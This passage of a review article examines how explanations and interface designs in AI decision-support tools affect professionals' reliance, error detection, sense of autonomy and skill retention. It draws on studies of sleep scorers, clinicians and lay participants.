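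A lack of knowledge is much harder to notice. The junior doctor in the bedside example felt in control but could not tell that the diagnosis was wrong. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research on a "perception-behavior gap", where clinicians say they are sceptical of AI advice but rely on it anyway. In the chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, doctors were sometimes unaware that the type of explanation had influenced them. Explanations are meant to give professionals knowledge and do not change which actions are available, so feeling autonomous is a particularly poor guide to whether an explanation has worked.

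The way professionals use explanations can widen the gap between feeling in control and being in control. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician would open an explanation if the system's risk rating differed from their own impression, but probably not if the two agreed. The paper describes this use of explanations as a safeguard for clinicians' agency. Explanations can help clinicians defend or reconsider a judgment when they disagree with the system, but not when both have made the same mistake, because the clinician feels confirmed and probably won't open one.

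Some professionals ask for the knowledge they are missing. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a healthcare worker wanted a bleeding-detection system to warn users when "your data doesn't match how I was trained". Such a warning might make a doctor feel less secure but more able to catch an error. Explanations could also contrast the system's choice with the one a person would probably make. The next section describes an experiment in which such explanations increased participants' sense of autonomy.

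To learn whether professionals who feel more autonomous also catch more errors, researchers would need to give them right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and measure both. None of the experiments on felt autonomy described here did this. The students in the sepsis and business experiments only rated scenarios, and the drone experiment varied choices instead of explanations.

Even when felt autonomy is a poor measure of control, it matters because professionals who lose it may act to get it back. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main task had become entering applicants' data into an AI system and passing on its decisions. The officers began manipulating the data to influence the result. They regained some power over who received a loan, but the system was now deciding from altered data, and its explanation would have misled later readers about the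 applicant.

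## Which designs leave the judgment with the professional?

The loan officers who altered applicants' data were trying to regain influence they had lost to the system. Designers can give professionals a legitimate way to use their judgment by changing when advice appears, what appears with it, or what users can correct. Most tests of such designs used lay people doing short online tasks. The main evidence from professionals comes from eight sleep scorers and a small experiment with physicians.

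### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some designs make people think about a case before they can accept advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). For the junior doctor reading a chest X-ray, they would work like this:

- The X-ray appears alone and the doctor enters a finding. The system's finding and explanation then appear, and the doctor can change the answer.
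- The X-ray appears with a button, and the advice stays hidden until the doctor clicks it.
- The X-ray appears alone, and the advice follows after a delay.

These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and explanation immediately. But Kornowicz (2024) notes in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that they did not improve performance. Participants probably also rejected more correct advice, or replaced the system's wrong answers with their own wrong answers. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) report in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that participants also liked these designs less.

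Deciding before seeing the system's advice may not protect people's judgment if the explanation that follows is persuasive enough. In the 2025 experiment, one group of lay people made a choice and then read why the system's choice was better than theirs. When the system was wrong, they followed it 59% of the time, compared with 58% for people who saw the advice and an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suspect that an argument against a person's own answer is especially convincing. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, whether physicians made their judgment before or after seeing the advice also had no clear effect on how much they deferred to it.

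### Sleep scorers who worked alone first

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* tested a similar design with eight professional sleep scorers, each with at least four years of experience. Scorers mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea.

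When help came from the start, the recording opened with the system's suspected arousals highlighted. The scorer could accept, move or ignore them, and add others. When help came afterwards, the scorer first marked about three hours of sleep without help, then saw the system's suggestions on the same recording and could revise the marks. Scorers used each arrangement once with suggestions only and once with explanations as well, which included a confidence curve and a feature attribution for the recorded signals.

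The study reports that explanations improved performance by about 30% when help came afterwards. It measured performance as each scorer's F1 score divided by the system's F1 score on the same recording. The F1 score is high only if a scorer finds most of the true arousals and marks few false ones.

| Help | Scorers' average F1 | System's F1 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, suggestions only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
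| From the start, with explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Afterwards, suggestions only | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Afterwards, with explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

When the scorers got help afterwards, their own F1 was only about 13% higher with explanations (0.59 against 0.52). The rest of the 30% is there because the system did worse on the recording with explanations. Each row comes from a different patient, so differences between patients could explain some or all of the improvement.

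The scores in the table also measure agreement with the hospital markings used to train the system. Scorers who accept more suggestions will tend to move closer to those markings, whether or not the markings are right. The researchers therefore compared the scorers with a second standard, a consensus based mainly on the scorers' own unaided work. Against this consensus, the average F1 was 0.57 both before and after help. By the reported counts, the average scorer gained about 13 true arousals and 34 false ones over two recordings. Scorers rarely deleted their own marks, and they added more marks when the suggestions came with explanations. The researchers concluded that, on average, scorers could not reliably tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

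This consensus is also an imperfect standard, because the scorers agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance, and a consensus built from unaided work may favour unaided work.

Working alone first did have one clear advantage, because scorers who must first mark the recording themselves cannot look only at the passages that the system highlights. When unexplained help came from the start, one scorer checked only those passages, and so could not have noticed an arousal that the system had missed. Totals were also closer to the hospital's when scorers worked alone first. Scorers counted 14% too few arousals when explained help came afterwards, and 43% too few when unexplained help came from the start, though again with different patients.

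Both the second pass and the explanations took extra time, and most scorers preferred help from the start. Seven of the eight were willing to adopt the system with minor changes or none.

### Evidence without a verdict

A system can also leave out the recommendation. Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". The doctor's first screen might list two likely explanations of the X-ray: an enlarged heart, or a normal heart that looks large because of the angle of the beam. The doctor picks one to examine, and the system lists the evidence for and against it. The doctor can then examine the other, and the system does not indicate which is right. Miller argues that this suits how people decide, because they tend to narrow the options by intuition and then weigh the pros and cons of the rest.

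The first tests produced conflicting results. In an experiment by Le and colleagues (2024), which Kornowicz describes, people sorted houses into three price bands. Evidence without a recommendation improved their decisions and did not slow them down. Kornowicz then tested the idea with 375 lay people in Germany. Each read 20 facts about each of four people, such as their age and education, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income.

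The Brier score measures how accurate such estimates are, and lower scores are better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the estimated probability and o is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person earned more and 0.64 if they earned less. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Support | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
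| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The design in the last row is closest to Miller's proposal, because participants chose when to look at the evidence. It had the worst score, but the differences in accuracy were not significant, and with only four estimates per person, the measure is very noisy. The differences in time are clearer, as all three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the group that saw only a recommendation. Participants did not find any version significantly more demanding.

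Only 63% of the participants who had buttons for opening the evidence opened both kinds for every case. When explaining their decisions, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the people they were judging, compared with 3.1 among participants without support. Kornowicz suggests that they may have left some of the thinking to the system even though it gave no verdict. But about half of them wrote about the AI, which may instead explain why they mentioned fewer facts.

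The evidence consisted of feature attributions, with bars showing how strongly each fact counted for or against a high income. Anyone who compared the bars on the two sides could roughly work out the system's answer.

De Vries, Franke and Schrills, in *Can Less Be More?*, compared two systems with 11 physicians and 10 medical students, who assessed forearm fractures in children. One system recommended a diagnosis and a treatment and gave reasons for them. The other let users test several possibilities and gave feedback on each. Medical experts had written all the output, including some that was deliberately wrong. The effect of changing the system did not differ significantly between physicians and students, either overall or on the cases with wrong output, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The direction of the results is also unclear,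 because the paper gives conflicting explanations of what a positive number means.

A third version still gives verdicts, but shows two that conflict. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe an experiment in which clinicians and medical students see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument. The diagnoses come from either one system or two. Participants also rate how much they felt steered, how much the decision felt like their own and how responsible they felt for it. The experiment could therefore show whether clinicians who feel more in control also diagnose more accurately, but the paper reports no results. All participants use an ordinary system for the first five cases and see competing diagnoses for the next five, so the effect of practice could be mistaken for an effect of the design.

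### Evidence next to a verdict

In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence*, 208 lay participants saw a claim, the system's verdict of true or false, a certainty score and two closed boxes, each containing a document of evidence that they could open with a click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty. All participants then chose either to use the verdict, which was wrong in half of the cases, or to do more research.

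Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a much wider gap than in most of the experiments described so far. Explanations made no significant difference to this, but they did lead people to read less. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

The experiment cannot show how much the documents helped, because every group could open them. Participants could also reject a verdict without giving an answer of their own, which a doctor usually cannot do for long. But people clearly wanted the evidence. When the researchers asked people in a trial run to judge the claims themselves with no time limit, the participants often read the documents and ignored the system. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI.

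The ease of checking probably helped. In earlier studies that put the evidence behind links to other websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. A hospital system could show the relevant laboratory report next to the recommendation instead of linking to it.

### Contrasting the system's choice with a likely human one

An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the system's choice, but a doctor who was considering another drug may still wonder why that drug would be worse. To answer this question, Buçinca and colleagues predicted the user's likely choice and built explanations that compare it with the system's.

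Participants picked the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants first read that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and then that the AI suggested pilates. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The explanation left out Natalie's fitness and her preference for indoor groups, which did not help distinguish between the two exercises.

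The system produced this text in four steps:

1. A model scores each exercise on several dimensions, such as intensity and flexibility. It multiplies each score gᵢ by a weight wᵢ learned from an expert's choices, and the exercise with the highest total becomes the recommendation.
2. A second model, with weights learned from lay people's choices, predicts which other exercise a person would most likely pick.
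3. The system calculates wᵢ × (gᵢ for its own choice − gᵢ for the likely human choice) for each dimension. A positive result favours its own choice, a negative one favours the human choice, and the explanation leaves out any dimension where the result is zero.
4. A language model turns the remaining differences into sentences.

The researchers analysed results from 628 lay people. Each person judged five cases alone, then fourteen with one kind of support, then five more alone. The last five tested how well people judged once the support was removed, and the researchers adjusted the results for how well people had done at the start.

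| Support | Right afterwards, alone | Right with support | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 31% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who had seen contrasts with a predicted human choice later did better alone than people who had seen ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), but the gain of eight percentage points is less than half a question out of five. Predicting the human choice well may matter. People who had seen contrasts with a random exercise later got only 41% of answers right, though that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The comparison with people who had no support is less reliable, because the researchers excluded participants with very low accuracy only if they had used AI, which makes the AI groups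 look better.

Contrasts did not help people catch errors, possibly because of how the researchers built the task. Whenever the system was wrong, it compared its choice with an even worse one, so the right answer never appeared in the explanation. Doctors need the most protection when their own first idea is right and the system is wrong. In that case, the contrast would show the right answer with an argument against it.

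Participants felt more autonomous with a predicted contrast than with an ordinary explanation, and about as autonomous as people who had no AI. A random contrast had the same effect, so the feeling probably came from seeing two options. People who chose first and then read why the system's choice was better felt less autonomous and less competent.

Across all the groups with AI, people who felt more autonomous overrelied less but were also less accurate (a correlation of −0.15 for both). Both results make sense if these people followed less advice, whether right or wrong. The system was right 71% of the time and people alone about 30% of the time, so ignoring advice usually meant missing a right answer. The correlations are weak, each accounting for about 2% of the differences between people. Felt autonomy was not related to how much people learned.

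Professionals have not yet tested these explanations, but clinicians in a separate study by Jacobs and colleagues said they would like a system to compare its suggestion with the existing standard of care. That standard could replace the predicted human choice as the point of comparison. People who are more willing to consider opposing views may benefit more from predicted contrasts. After using them, these participants got 52% right, compared with 42% for those who were less willing.

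### Separate advice from separate data

Many systems combine several kinds of data, such as an X-ray and laboratory results, but show only one overall recommendation. A doctor might spot mistakes more easily if the screen also showed what the system concluded from each. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea with 240 lay people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. They saw photographs, specifications and the asking price, then the system's overall verdict. Half also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Some participants in each half received written explanations.

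Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% confidence interval 0% to 33%), increasing the share of correct decisions from about 62% to 65%. This gain came from accepting more correct advice, not from catching more errors.

Seeing the separate verdicts made participants worse at detecting errors. They overrode wrong advice 41.9% of the time when they saw only the overall verdict, and 35.8% when they also saw the separate ones. The decline occurred when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict.

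| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts agree: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Separate verdicts agree: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts conflict: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Separate verdicts conflict: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People seem to have treated agreement between the verdicts as confirmation. In this experiment, agreement did not indicate accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. All the verdicts also came from the same language model, so they could share mistakes. In a real system, agreement might be a sign of accuracy, and relying on it would then be reasonable. The paper suggests showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. This would avoid false reassurance,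 but people did not use conflicts in the experiment, so they would also need to know how likely an error is when the verdicts conflict.

### Finding out whether the advice was right

A system can also show users how each case turned out. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this outcome feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 lay people. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. They judged ten couples without help, then the same couples again with the AI's predictions. Some also saw bar charts of the factors behind the predictions, and some learned the actual outcome after each couple.

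The researchers measured reliance as the "weight of advice", the fraction of the gap between a person's initial estimate and the AI's prediction that the person closes. Someone who starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of 0.5. Feedback raised this weight by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The effect of explanations was at most about half as large, and it was not reliable.

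Feedback reduced errors significantly in the first experiment but not in the second, and explanations did not reduce them in either. People also reacted strongly to single failures. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, they relied on it less for the next couple of estimates and tended to make larger errors. One bad prediction is weak evidence that the next will be bad, so this reaction can lead people to disregard good advice.

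In many professions, feedback arrives late or not at all. A doctor may wait years to learn whether a predicted disease develops, and a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Where outcomes arrive quickly, users can learn from feedback how often the system is wrong, which explanations rarely reveal. To catch particular errors, users would also need to see which kinds of cases it gets wrong.

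### Letting users correct the system

Some systems let users change what goes into a recommendation. A model might first estimate features that a doctor can understand, such as the width of the heart, and base its finding only on those. The doctor sees the estimates and can correct any that look wrong, and the system then recalculates the finding. In the bedside example, the doctor could reduce the estimated heart width to allow for the angle of the beam.

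*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Furby and colleagues (2025) on this kind of model. Seeing the intermediate estimates made people agree with the model more but did not make them more accurate. Their agreement depended on how well the model performed only when they could change the estimates. In another experiment the paper cites, people who gave their opinion on each aspect of a decision and discussed disagreements with the system relied on it more appropriately than people who had ordinary explanations.

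At the car-parts chain studied by Kesavan and colleagues, professionals raised profits by adjusting the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm. But a control only helps if the user knows something the system does not. A doctor who does not know about the angle of the beam, for example, would leave the heart width unchanged.

A design could also let users adjust how readily the system raises a flag. The sleep-scoring system flagged a possible arousal whenever its confidence exceeded 0.11, a low threshold meant to avoid missing any. With a threshold of 0.29, the system's own F1 score against the scorers' consensus would have risen from 0.51 to 0.59. A scorer who saw many false suggestions might have benefited from raising the threshold, at the risk of missing more arousals. Although the scorers could choose how much detail the explanations showed, the study did not test whether they would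 have set a better threshold.

### Skills after the support is gone

A professional who loses the skill to do a task alone will also find it harder to judge advice about it. Few of the experiments tested for this loss of skill. In the studies of income estimates, fact-checking, used cars and speed dating, participants did not judge new cases alone after using the system. The sleep scorers marked at least one new recording alone afterwards, but the study did not analyse whether their unaided work had changed.

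Asking professionals for their own judgment first gives them practice on every case, so it should help preserve their skill, but the results described here do not show whether it does. There is better evidence for leaving out the recommendation. In an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), which Buçinca and colleagues cite, people improved their own decision-making when they saw only explanations and had to work out the answer themselves, but not when they also saw recommendations. The exercise experiment shows that people can also learn while seeing recommendations, if the explanation addresses the mistake they were likely to make.

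That experiment tested people in the same session, so it does not show whether they would remember anything a month later. It also taught simple facts that apply to many cases, for example that pilates improves flexibility. Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in tasks like hiring, which offer fewer such facts.

Decision support can also leave people worse off. The lay investors in the experiment by Bauer and colleagues still made poorer decisions after they stopped receiving explanations.

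The evidence of long-term skill loss among professionals comes from accounting. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied people who had spent years using a system for managing fixed assets. Their loss of skill became apparent only when the system was discontinued. A hospital could check for such a loss earlier by regularly having its doctors read some X-rays without decision support.
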